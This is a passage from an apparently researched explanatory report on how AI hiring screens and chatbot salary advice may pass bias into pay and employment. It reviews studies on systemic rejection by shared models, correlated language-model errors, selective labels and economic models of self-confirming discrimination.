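The three gaps give a rough idea of how much of a lower request reaches an offer. The gap in initial offers was about 76% of the gap in requests (2.2 ÷ 2.9), and the gap in final offers was about 48%. If a worker moved her request only halfway towards a chatbot's figure, about 24% of the difference between her original request and that figure would reach the final offer. These estimates assume that the gap in requests caused the gaps in offers, and the final offers cover only the candidates whom employers chose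 to hire.

Workers' requests may matter less than this. Tadjfar and Wang, two economists at MIT, propose a model in which a few discriminatory firms lead every firm to offer women less. The other firms can make low offers because they expect women to have worse alternatives. In an experiment with recruiters, Tadjfar and Wang found that firms did expect other firms to offer women less. In their model, workers cannot close the gap by changing their own behaviour. Hired may be a special case, because each employer saw a woman's request before making an offer. If the economists' argument holds elsewhere, biased advice to employers would be the bigger concern, since an AI model that predicts lower pay for women would confirm what firms already expect.

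### Benchmarks and encouragement to negotiate

Employers also change pay when they learn what others are paying. In *What's My Employee Worth?*, Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia (2022) studied US firms that gained access to a tool showing the market salary for each job title. They compared the change in pay at those firms with the change elsewhere and found that access to the tool reduced the spread of salaries by 25%.

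If new employees' salaries typically differ from the market benchmark by $8,000, a 25% reduction would cut the gap to $6,000, as if each employer had moved a quarter of the way to the benchmark. The 25% is an average, so some employers may have followed the tool closely while others ignored it or already knew the market rate.

The tool drew on real payroll data, which employers have more reason to trust than a chatbot's estimate. It also gave one figure for everyone with the same job title, which could bring men's and women's salaries closer together even if the figure was wrong. A model adds a gender gap when an employer gives it a named candidate's résumé and asks what that candidate should earn. If the employer asks only about the job, the estimate may be poor, but it will be the same for every candidate.

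Advice can also affect whether someone negotiates at all. *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) reports two experiments with US technology workers. In the first, some job seekers received a short message that encouraged them to negotiate and told them how many people negotiate and how often it works. The share who negotiated rose from 53.7% to 61.0%, and the share who got a better offer rose from 30.3% to 36.8%. Nearly nine in ten of the extra attempts seem to have succeeded. The effect was about three times as large for women as for men, but the estimate for women is imprecise because the sample included few of them.

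A discount of more than 80% on personal coaching had almost no effect on negotiation, partly because only 2.9% of those offered it signed up. In the second experiment, the researchers recruited people who were more interested in coaching. The discount raised the share who used coaching by 24 percentage points but still did not significantly increase the number who negotiated.

The message came from researchers rather than a chatbot, and the participants were unusually well paid: the control group earned about $221,000 on average. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot's encouragement could matter more than the exact salary it recommends. If a model encouraged men more often than women, the harm could be much larger than comparing its recommended salaries would show.

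### From a suggested gap to a realised one

The effect of biased wage suggestions on average pay depends on three quantities:

average realised pay gap = exposure × pass-through × suggested gap

Exposure is the share of workers whose pay could be affected by a model's suggestion because they or their employer asked for one. The suggested gap is the difference in the pay the model suggests for equally qualified people in two groups.

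As an illustration, take a salary of $80,000 and a model that suggests 2% less for women, which is within the range of the audits. The suggested gap is $1,600. If half of workers are exposed and 40% of the gap passes through to their pay, then

0.5 × 0.4 × $1,600 = $320 a year

This is 0.4% of the salary. Exposed women lose an average of $640, and the others lose nothing. None of these inputs is an estimate for the whole economy, and the pass-through is the least certain. The average gap would be $80 with a pass-through of 10% and $640 with one of 80%.

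Multiplying the average suggested gap by the average pass-through can also understate the realised gap if the people who trust a model most receive the most biased advice. Suppose half of the exposed workers ignore a model with a 1% gap, while the other half use one with a 3% gap and have a pass-through of 80%. The two averages are still 2% and 40%, but the average realised gap is $480 instead of $320.

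As with hiring scores, the effect of adopting a model depends on what it replaces. If a woman would otherwise have accepted $1,000 less than a man, and the chatbot's advice narrows the gap to $640, she is $360 better off even though the advice is biased. The formula also leaves out people who lose a job because of a low hiring score.

Researchers could measure pass-through directly by randomly varying the salary that a chatbot suggests to job seekers and recording what they request and what employers pay. If raising the suggestion by $1,000 increased final pay by $400 on average, the pass-through would be 40%. The same experiment could show whether women and men follow the advice equally closely. If women followed it more closely, a model that gave everyone the same low figure would still widen the pay gap.

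## What happens when many employers use the same model

When employers use the same model and one of them wrongly rejects an applicant, the others are likely to make the same mistake.

On average, the pymetrics algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications. Suppose ten employers each reject applicants at that rate and decide independently. The chance that all ten reject the same person is

0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.00016

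If ten employers each independently rejected 41.8% of the same applicants, about one applicant in 6,000 (0.016%) would be rejected by all ten. If all ten used one model with the same cut-off, they would all reject the same 41.8%. An audit of any single employer would find the same rejection rate in both cases.

The figure of 0.016% is only a first approximation, because it is calculated as if all applicants and all positions were alike. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and half are weak, and each employer has a 20% chance of rejecting a strong applicant and a 64% chance of rejecting a weak one. The average rejection rate is still 42%, but about 0.58% of applicants would now be rejected by all ten independent employers, roughly 35 times as many as before. The share rejected everywhere can also rise if some people apply only to very selective positions. A high rate of systemic rejection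 therefore doesn't prove that employers share an error, because they may simply agree about who is weak.

### One vendor and 156 employers

In May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Their own data come from pymetrics, whose game-based models were not language models, so the study shows what screening with a shared model can do but doesn't measure how often chatbots would do it.

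Most pymetrics clients had their own models, but the models all used the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect a person's applications to other employers for most of a year. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, though few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. Most of the overlap came from different models that gave similar weight to the same results.

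Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, the algorithms rejected 10% from all four, compared with the 3% that the simple calculation predicts. Among the 522 who applied to ten, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten. That is only about 21 people, so the result for four applications is much more reliable. The study counts "do not recommend" as a rejection. It has no record of employers' final decisions, but employers were unlikely to consider these applicants further.

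Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with a more careful baseline than 0.418¹⁰. For each applicant, they multiplied the actual rejection rates of the positions that person applied to. The observed rate of systemic rejection was higher than this baseline at every number of applications. The baseline accounts for differences between positions but not between applicants, which could matter a lot. In the example with strong and weak applicants, four independent employers would all reject about 8.5% of people, close to the 10% in the data. With ten employers, the figure falls to only 0.6%, so a wider spread of ability would be needed to explain the 4%.

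The researchers also asked whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere. An algorithm gives the same output for the same input, so pymetrics could run old game results through models for jobs the applicants had never sought. It did this for 939 people and 495 models. Every person passed at least 52 models, but someone who passes only 52 of the 495 and applies to ten at random still has about a one in three chance of being rejected by all ten.

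People don't apply at random, so a second version of the analysis limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had actually faced. Applicants had to try 25 models to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Getting a job would usually take more attempts than that, because passing a model only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

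### Racial gaps that pooling hides

The vendor's published analysis had found no adverse impact because it pooled all positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) illustrates the problem using a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If the tool recommended 60 of 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30 of 100 for finance jobs, and 45 of 100 White applicants for each, both groups would have a pooled rate of 45%, but the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance would be 0.67.

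In the pymetrics data, positions with smaller gaps seem to have diluted the overall gap more than positions with gaps in the opposite direction did. The algorithms had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 positions and on White applicants in only four. Those 82 positions drew 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and the positions with an adverse impact on Asian applicants drew 14.74% of theirs. If the algorithms had recommended these groups as often as the most favoured group in each affected position, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed. The true numbers may be higher, since most applicants did not report their race.

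The games included no questions about applicants' names or race. In an interview with Smith (*Q&A*, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but stressed that the paper has no causal evidence. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants pop balloons, and Bana noted that risk may look very different to someone at the poverty line. If so, the game could also penalise applicants for growing up poor. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

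Bommasani and colleagues measured adverse impact and systemic rejection separately, so their results don't establish whether Black applicants were more likely than White applicants to be rejected everywhere. Gaps that recur across positions would tend to produce that difference.

### The comparison with 108 large companies

To test whether systemic rejection is unusual, Bommasani and colleagues used data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment with fictitious applicants. The baseline of independent decisions predicted the rate of systemic rejection in that data well. For ten applications, the predicted rate was 6.4% and the observed rate was 3.2%, a difference that could easily be chance in a group of 124. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised algorithms.

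The comparison is slightly unfair. The experimenters made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, and none of them sent the same résumé to every employer, so Bommasani and colleagues had to reconstruct applicants by grouping résumés that shared a name, race, gender, age group and a few other details, such as club memberships. Work histories could differ within a group. These applicants had almost no lasting differences in ability for employers to agree on, so the outcomes would look independent even if the employers were excellent and consistent judges.

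Real applicants differ in ability, and careful human recruiters would also reject some of them repeatedly. The experiment suggests that employers had no strong shared dislike of particular names, but it cannot show how often human employers would all reject the same real person. A fairer test would be to let a random half of applicants replay the games before each application. If those applicants faced less systemic rejection than the rest, repeated measurement error must be part of the cause.

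### Different language models, similar errors

Employers that use models from different companies can still make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. More accurate models had more similar errors, so errors may not become more varied as models improve.

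Some of that correlation may come from measuring the models' errors against human ratings. If a human rating was too low, both models would appear to have rated that résumé too high, and their "errors" would match even if both were right. But the models also made the same errors on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

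The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for the job.

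### Ten models before and after post-training

Bone and colleagues looked for the source of this agreement by testing ten open models from different developers, each before and after post-training. The models chose between two invented candidates for professional jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age, and gave each model each choice 20 times. They counted a candidate as systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. For comparison, ten independent coin tosses would give at least nine tails about 1.1% of the time. The systemic rejection rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

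Models can agree because they share a bias or because they all pick the better candidate. To separate the two, Bone and colleagues varied the candidate's name or graduation year and measured the correlation between the resulting changes in each pair of models' choices. Post-training raised this correlation by 0.092. They then averaged out the effects of race, gender and age and measured the correlation between the remaining choices, which post-training raised by 0.377. Most of the increase in systemic rejection therefore came from agreement about something other than demographic traits.

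Bone and colleagues think merit mostly explains why the models' choices agreed. After post-training, the match between a candidate's background and the job explained 16.5% of the variation in choices, up from 9.3%. Race, gender and age explained about 1.6%, almost the same as before. However, the researchers measured the match by comparing the wording of candidates' titles, degrees and skills with the wording of the vacancy, and they had no data on job performance. Much of the agreement remains unexplained, and some of it could reflect a shared preference for a certain university or piece of software. Merit is a likely cause of the agreement, but the study doesn't prove it.

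The clearest shared bias was against older candidates. After post-training, all ten models favoured candidates aged 22 to 35 over those aged 45 to 58, with gaps ranging from 1.2 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 to 12.7 for GLM 4. Post-training increased the average penalty by 3.6 points, and the penalty grew in eight of the ten models. As a result, the post-trained models systemically rejected 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. The models tended to favour women and Black candidates, but the effects of post-training on race and gender were smaller and depended heavily on one or two models.

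Post-training made systemic rejection more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training and from 12.2% to 21.7% after it. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

The age penalty may also depend on how little the profiles contained. Each listed a current job title, a degree, a university and some skills, but no work history. Changing the graduation year from 2015 to 1995 therefore implied 20 more years in the workforce but added no experience to the profile. A real older applicant would usually list more experience, which could reduce the penalty.

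One of the developers, AllenAI, publishes versions of its Olmo model from each stage of post-training. The age penalty rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and barely changed afterwards. That stage also increased the weight the model gives to qualifications more than any other stage did. If other models behave the same way, developers can't remove the bias by skipping that stage without also making the model a worse judge of applicants.

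When the researchers asked the same models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, systemic rejection ranged from 47% to 55% across demographic groups. Because the level depends heavily on the format and the cut-off, the 17.3% is not an estimate of how many real people would be shut out, and the comparison before and after post-training is more informative than either number alone.

### How a better model can lead to worse hiring

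Even without any bias, a shared model can make hiring worse overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm that would give both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

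The problem arises with the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the top-ranked candidate and the second must take the runner-up. If the second firm instead makes its own independent ranking, and that ranking puts a different person first, that person is on average better than the algorithm's runner-up.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any employer. When a firm ranks them itself, each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. When the algorithm ranks them, each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking 0.46 times as likely. This is the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. The algorithm puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

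| The firm uses | Competitor uses its own ranking | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whether or not its competitor uses it. But when both firms use it, the quality of their hires averages 6.18, compared with 6.21 when neither does.

The loss in this example is tiny, and later work suggests that such losses are usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a similar market and concludes that a shared algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms take their competitors' behaviour into account instead of just following the ranking. For instance, a firm could approach a good candidate whom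 the others are likely to overlook. Even when a shared ranking reduces the total value of hires only slightly, the people it ranks wrongly can lose a lot.

### The same number of jobs

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make the most important objection to worries about systemic rejection. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share a model. Even with a shared model, rejection by one employer doesn't have to mean rejection by the next, because each top-ranked candidate can take only one job. Someone ranked 40th loses to higher-ranked candidates at first but gets an offer once those candidates have taken other jobs.

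Peng and Garg had made the same point with a formal model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023). They also found that people who get jobs do better when employers share a model, because anyone whose score is high enough for one employer is acceptable to all of them and can choose a favourite. Kim and colleagues tested this with language models and real résumés, in a simulation with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Applicants who found work got employers they liked more when all the firms used one model.

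The objection's arithmetic is right, so a rate of systemic rejection is not an unemployment rate. The simulations that produced the 17.3% and the 20% held each employer's standards fixed and did not let employers move down the list to fill their vacancies. But the objection assumes that employers fill the same number of jobs either way. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that employers might all pursue the same few people and leave some positions unfilled, though there is little evidence on how often this happens.

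A shared model could help poorer applicants. When employers judge independently, each application is another chance, which favors people with the time and money to send many. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they shared a model. Peng and Garg cite figures from US college admissions, where students who sent at least 15 applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Wealthier applicants may have less of an advantage in hiring now that AI tools have made applications easy to send.

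### Who is left out, and for how long

A shared hiring algorithm can change who is left without a job, even if the number of people without jobs stays the same. In Peng and Garg's model, every employer rejects an able applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates, and a weaker applicant whom it overrates gets a job instead. If employers judge applicants independently, the able applicant needs only one of them to recognise their ability. As the number of independent employers grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each employer is a poor judge.

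This result holds only if errors are independent and rarely extreme. Hedden and Raghavan point out that human errors are not independent either, since hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with a foreign accent. If employers sometimes make huge errors, one far too generous score can be enough to get a job, and independent hiring becomes nearly random. A shared model could also combine many separate assessments, and in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a model that averaged all the firms' assessments chose slightly better people than independent firms did. Building such a model might be too expensive, because someone would have to collect all the information that the separate firms use.

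Hedden and Raghavan studied bias against groups, which Peng and Garg did not. They found that a shared model could raise, lower or not change the chance that every member of some group ends up without a job, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. But social mobility can suffer even when no group is shut out entirely. Suppose 500 older and 500 younger people, all equally qualified, compete for 900 jobs. Without bias, about 50 people in each group miss out. If a shared age bias changes this to 60 older and 40 younger people, the total is still 100, but the risk of missing out is now 12% for an older applicant and 8% for a younger one. Biases can partly cancel out when they differ between employers, as when some companies favour men and others favour women, but not when all employers share the same bias.

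The harm also depends on whether the same people miss out each time. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 900 one-year jobs, every year for ten years. If each year's outcome is independent of the last, people spend an average of one year out of work and almost nobody is out of work for all ten. If the ranking never changes, the same 100 people never work. The total time out of work is the same in both cases, but long unemployment damages a career more than a short gap does.

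Hedden and Raghavan doubt that shared models would produce this second pattern. They argue that a good algorithm should update its ranking as people gain experience and credentials, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same person out year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three people A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each has one job to fill. The firms hire A and C, and B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. If both firms instead used the ranking A, B, C, C would be left out the first year but hired the next if the ranking were reversed.

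How quickly real systems update is an empirical question. Pymetrics kept game results for 330 days, so someone who improved during that time would usually still have been judged on their old results. Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider the failure to explore perhaps the strongest objection to shared models. In their simulations, people chose whichever of two options looked better at the time, and they were less likely to discover the better one when they all pooled their information than when they were split into separate groups. When a hiring model underrates someone, the evidence needed to correct the mistake may never appear, because no employer using the model gives that person a job.

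## How past decisions shape later predictions and workers' choices

An employer who overrates an applicant finds out when the new employee does badly. Underrated applicants are usually not hired, so the employer never sees how well they would have done.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem because outcomes, or labels, exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Suppose 70% of workers in each of two groups would do well in a job, and an employer hires only from groups in which it expects at least 60% to succeed. If it wrongly expects 90% of one group to succeed, it hires from that group, sees 70% succeed and corrects its estimate. If it wrongly expects 50%, it never hires from that group and its estimate stays at 50%. Underestimates can therefore last when they stop the employer from hiring, whereas overestimates tend to disappear.

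A hiring imbalance can continue without any prejudice. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models a series of firms that each try to hire the most productive worker. The majority and minority groups start out equal, but the same characteristics on an application can indicate different levels of productivity in each group, and firms have to learn how to interpret them. As long as firms hire only from the majority, nobody learns how to judge minority applicants, so the imbalance persists.

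### A hiring game with four invented groups

Language models can develop biases about groups from a few chance results. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a 40-round game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on hiring. Each round has one vacancy, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, and four applicants who differ only in their group: Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki. The player picks an applicant, sees whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. Players don't know that the chance of success is 90% for every group in every job.

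The game's 20 jobs fall into four classes, and a stratification index measures how far each group ends up concentrated in particular classes:

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs

Entropy measures how evenly a group's jobs are spread across the four classes. It is 2 when each class has the same number of jobs and 0 when all the jobs are in one class. The index rises as entropy falls, from 0 (no segregation) to 2 (complete segregation). If every group had 85% of its jobs in one class and 15% in another, the index would be 1.39, the average for the most advanced models in the study.

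| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because 40 hires are too few to even out completely. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors, and models that did better on a standard one-question test of bias tended to do worse in the game. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

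Early luck seems to explain most of the segregation. The jobs each group ended up in usually changed from one run of a model to the next. When Wu and colleagues asked about single vacancies, with no earlier results to learn from, the models did not systematically put any group in a particular class of job.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still segregated strongly when the game used real racial groups and jobs stereotypically associated with them, with indexes from 1.21 to 1.52. But they now made much the same assignments each time, which suggests that they were relying on existing stereotypes. Paired audits of recent models, however, mostly find small racial gaps. The results may differ because the game gave the models only a group label, with no qualifications to judge.

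In the main version of the game, segregation did not reduce the player's chance of success, because every choice was equally likely to succeed. Wu and colleagues therefore tried another version, in which each group was best at a different class of job and success rates ranged from 75% to 90%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and they did no better after 80 rounds. Even a careful player would have struggled, because 80 rounds spread evenly allow only five trials of each group in each class. A success rate estimated from five trials has a standard error of about 17 percentage points, which is more than the real difference between the best and worst groups.

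Real applications also contain much more information. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, and adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. A model that reads full résumés would probably rely less on group labels than these models did.

The most effective change was to pay the player for trying different groups. For each hire, the player received a bonus on top of the point for success:

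bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + the group's earlier hires in that class of jobs)

The first Tufa in a class of jobs earned a bonus point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. With this bonus, almost all the models spread the groups more evenly than random assignment did, although Gemini continued to segregate them. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, helped less. However, the bonus rewards variety even when there is nothing left to learn, so it lowered the success rate when each group really was suited to a different class of job.

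### An uncertainty bonus for real applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a more selective bonus on records of real job applications. Their algorithm gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are hard to predict:

score = predicted chance of being hired if interviewed + bonus for uncertainty

Suppose the algorithm predicts a 20% chance for one applicant, give or take 2 points, and an 18% chance for another, give or take 6. If it adds the margin of error to each prediction as a bonus, their scores are 22 and 24, and the second applicant gets the interview. The result then goes into the data, so the next prediction for a similar applicant is less uncertain and the bonus is smaller. If people like the second applicant do badly, they stop getting interviews.

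The records cover 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between 2016 and 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Li and colleagues compared the company's recruiters with this algorithm and with a conventional one. Both algorithms updated their data as results came in, but the conventional one chose whom to interview using only its predictions, while the other also counted the value of learning.

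| Who chose the interviews | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm using the prediction only | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with an uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The conventional algorithm cut their share of interviews by more than half, even though it was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. Adding the uncertainty bonus lowered the hiring rate by 5 percentage points but raised the Black and Hispanic share almost sixfold. Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did. Even when race, ethnicity and gender were hidden from the algorithms, the one with the bonus still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

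The study also has missing data, because the company interviewed only the people its recruiters had chosen. Li and colleagues used the results of similar applicants who were interviewed to estimate how the others would have done. These estimates would be too high if the recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data do not record. Li and colleagues could check for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters probably weren't noticing much beyond what the data recorded.

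A hire shows only that the company liked a person and that the person accepted. If the interviewers were biased, both algorithms would learn to choose people the interviewers favoured. Performance ratings and promotions suggested that the people the algorithms chose were also good employees, but these records covered only a small number of workers.

### When training seems less worthwhile

Workers also respond to how they expect employers to treat them. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how this can keep two equally able groups unequal. In its model, a better job requires training, which costs some people more than others. Employers can't see who has trained, only each applicant's group and an imperfect test result.

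A worker trains if

cost of training ≤ value of the job × (chance of hire if trained − chance of hire if untrained)

Suppose workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the job is worth 10 to each worker. If training raises the chance of being hired by 0.6, it is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6, so the 60% of workers whose costs are 6 or less will train. If it raises the chance by only 0.3, 30% will train.

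Either share can become permanent. Suppose trained applicants pass the test 30% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result, while untrained applicants fail 60% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Employers hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails. They hire someone with an unclear result only if that person is at least 50% likely to have trained. If employers believe that 60% of a group has trained, the probability for an unclear result is

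(0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 72%

If they believe that only 30% has trained, it is

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 43%

Employers therefore hire people with unclear results from the first group but not from the second.

| Employers' belief about the share who train | Chance of hire if trained | Chance of hire if untrained | Share who then train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
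| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

Both beliefs are self-confirming because each leads workers to behave as employers expect. Employers hire 76% of the first group and 9% of the second, although the groups have the same abilities and training costs. Employers' beliefs about both groups would match records of who was qualified. A paired audit would still detect disparate treatment, since two applicants with the same unclear result get different decisions.

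A small error in employers' estimate would not push a group from the better outcome to the worse one. If the estimate for the first group fell from 60% to 50%, there would still be a 64% chance that an applicant with an unclear result had trained. Employers would keep hiring these applicants, 60% of the group would keep training, and the estimate would recover. The estimate would have to fall below about 36% to trap the group. Most gaps in audits of recent language models are only a few percentage points, so they could trap only a group already close to that threshold.

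Under the same formula, biased wage suggestions would have a small effect on training. If a chatbot convinces women that the job is worth 2% less, they value it at 9.8 instead of 10, and the share who train falls from 60% to 58.8%.

No single employer can end a self-confirming belief, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to intervene. If many employers shared a hiring model, changing how it treats unclear results could have a similar effect, because the standard would change at all of them at once, though the change could just as easily be for the worse.

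### Equal hiring rates and a temporary rule

Coate and Loury find that a government can eliminate employers' negative belief about a group by requiring them to hire the same share of each group. But this can fail if employers meet the target by lowering their standards so far that training makes little difference to whether someone is hired.

Suppose the second group in the example is a small minority. Employers can raise its hiring rate to 76% at the lowest cost by hiring everyone with an unclear result and some people who fail. An untrained applicant from this group then has a 60% chance of being hired. Training raises that to 100%, a gain of 0.4, so 40% of the group trains. This is better than 30% but below the other group's 60%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium because employers still correctly believe that the group is less qualified.

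The gains may not last if the government then drops the requirement. When 40% of the group is trained, an applicant with an unclear result has a 54% chance of being trained. Employers who require at least a 50% chance would keep hiring these applicants, and the share who train would rise to 60%. If employers required a 60% chance, they would reject these applicants again, and the share would return to 30%.

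In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2018) propose requiring firms to hire the same proportion of each group, but only for workers' first skilled jobs. After that, firms can hire freely based on individual performance. Workers still have a reason to train, because a first job doesn't guarantee the next one.

In their model, when more members of a group do well at work, training also becomes cheaper for the group's next generation, because it has better access to resources. The groups gradually become equal, and firms start to hire equal proportions without being required to. The requirement then has no effect, so the government can drop it. Ignoring group membership from the start may not achieve this. If one group's training costs are higher, a single standard excludes some of its most able members, and the costs stay high for the next generation.

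This theoretical result depends on favourable assumptions. Hu and Chen assume that the groups have the same distribution of ability and that later employers judge each worker only by that worker's record. If those employers also discriminated, the groups might never become equal. The model doesn't estimate how long the requirement would have to last, and progress could be slow because it depends partly on the next generation's training costs.

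Some evidence suggests that temporary pressure can have lasting effects. Li and colleagues cite one study in which temporary affirmative action led to persistent gains in minority representation, and another with a similar finding about firms that integrated after the First World War. The gains could also have come from employers learning about workers they had overlooked, so these studies don't confirm the link between generations in Hu and Chen's model.

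### When an early disadvantage grows

Whether a small initial preference fades or grows may depend on the kind of job. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2026) compares jobs where employers mainly notice failures, such as flying airliners or guarding prisoners, with jobs where they mainly notice successes, such as high-stakes sales or academic research.

Suppose an employer has one position and two new workers, A and B. It believes that A has a 50% chance of being highly able and B a 49% chance, so it tries A first. In a job that reveals failures, a less able worker eventually makes a serious mistake and a highly able worker never does. The longer A goes without a mistake, the more confident the employer becomes that A is highly able, so B gets a chance only if A fails.

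When the two workers start out almost equal, the ratio of their expected lifetime earnings is close to

B's earnings ÷ A's earnings = (1 − p) × λ ÷ (λ + r)

Here p is the chance that A is highly able, λ is the rate at which a less able worker makes revealing mistakes, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less future income is worth than income today. The first factor is the chance that B ever gets the job, and the second is the cost of waiting for it. If a less able worker makes such a mistake once every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and r is 5%, the ratio is

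0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.45

B can expect to earn about 45 cents for each dollar that A earns, although the employer saw almost no difference between them. Even if the employer could identify a less able worker immediately, B would expect to earn only 50 cents, because half the time A is highly able and never leaves.

In a job that reveals successes, the same initial preference nearly disappears. Only a highly able worker produces a breakthrough, so the employer's opinion of A falls with each day that passes without one. It reaches the employer's opinion of B after

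t = (1 ÷ λ) × ln[pₐ(1 − p_b) ÷ ((1 − pₐ)p_b)]

where pₐ and p_b are the two workers' initial chances of being highly able and λ is now the rate of breakthroughs. With chances of 50% and 49% and one breakthrough every two years, this takes about 29 days. The employer then divides the work equally between A and B until one of them has a breakthrough or it gives up on both.

Bardhi and colleagues cite an argument that most non-managerial jobs are ones that reveal failures, because employers value reliability more than an occasional brilliant result. In a version of the model with many workers and employers, the less favoured group's disadvantage in such jobs grows when jobs are scarce, so recessions could be especially harmful to that group.

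Flexible wages don't solve the problem. Workers in the less favoured group would accept lower pay to be hired early, but so would those in the favoured group. By the time employers start to hire the less favoured workers, those in the favoured group have already built good records and earn more.

Bardhi and colleagues cite research in which the Black–White earnings gap grew with experience, which fits the theory. The support is weak, because unequal training or discrimination in promotion could produce the same pattern.

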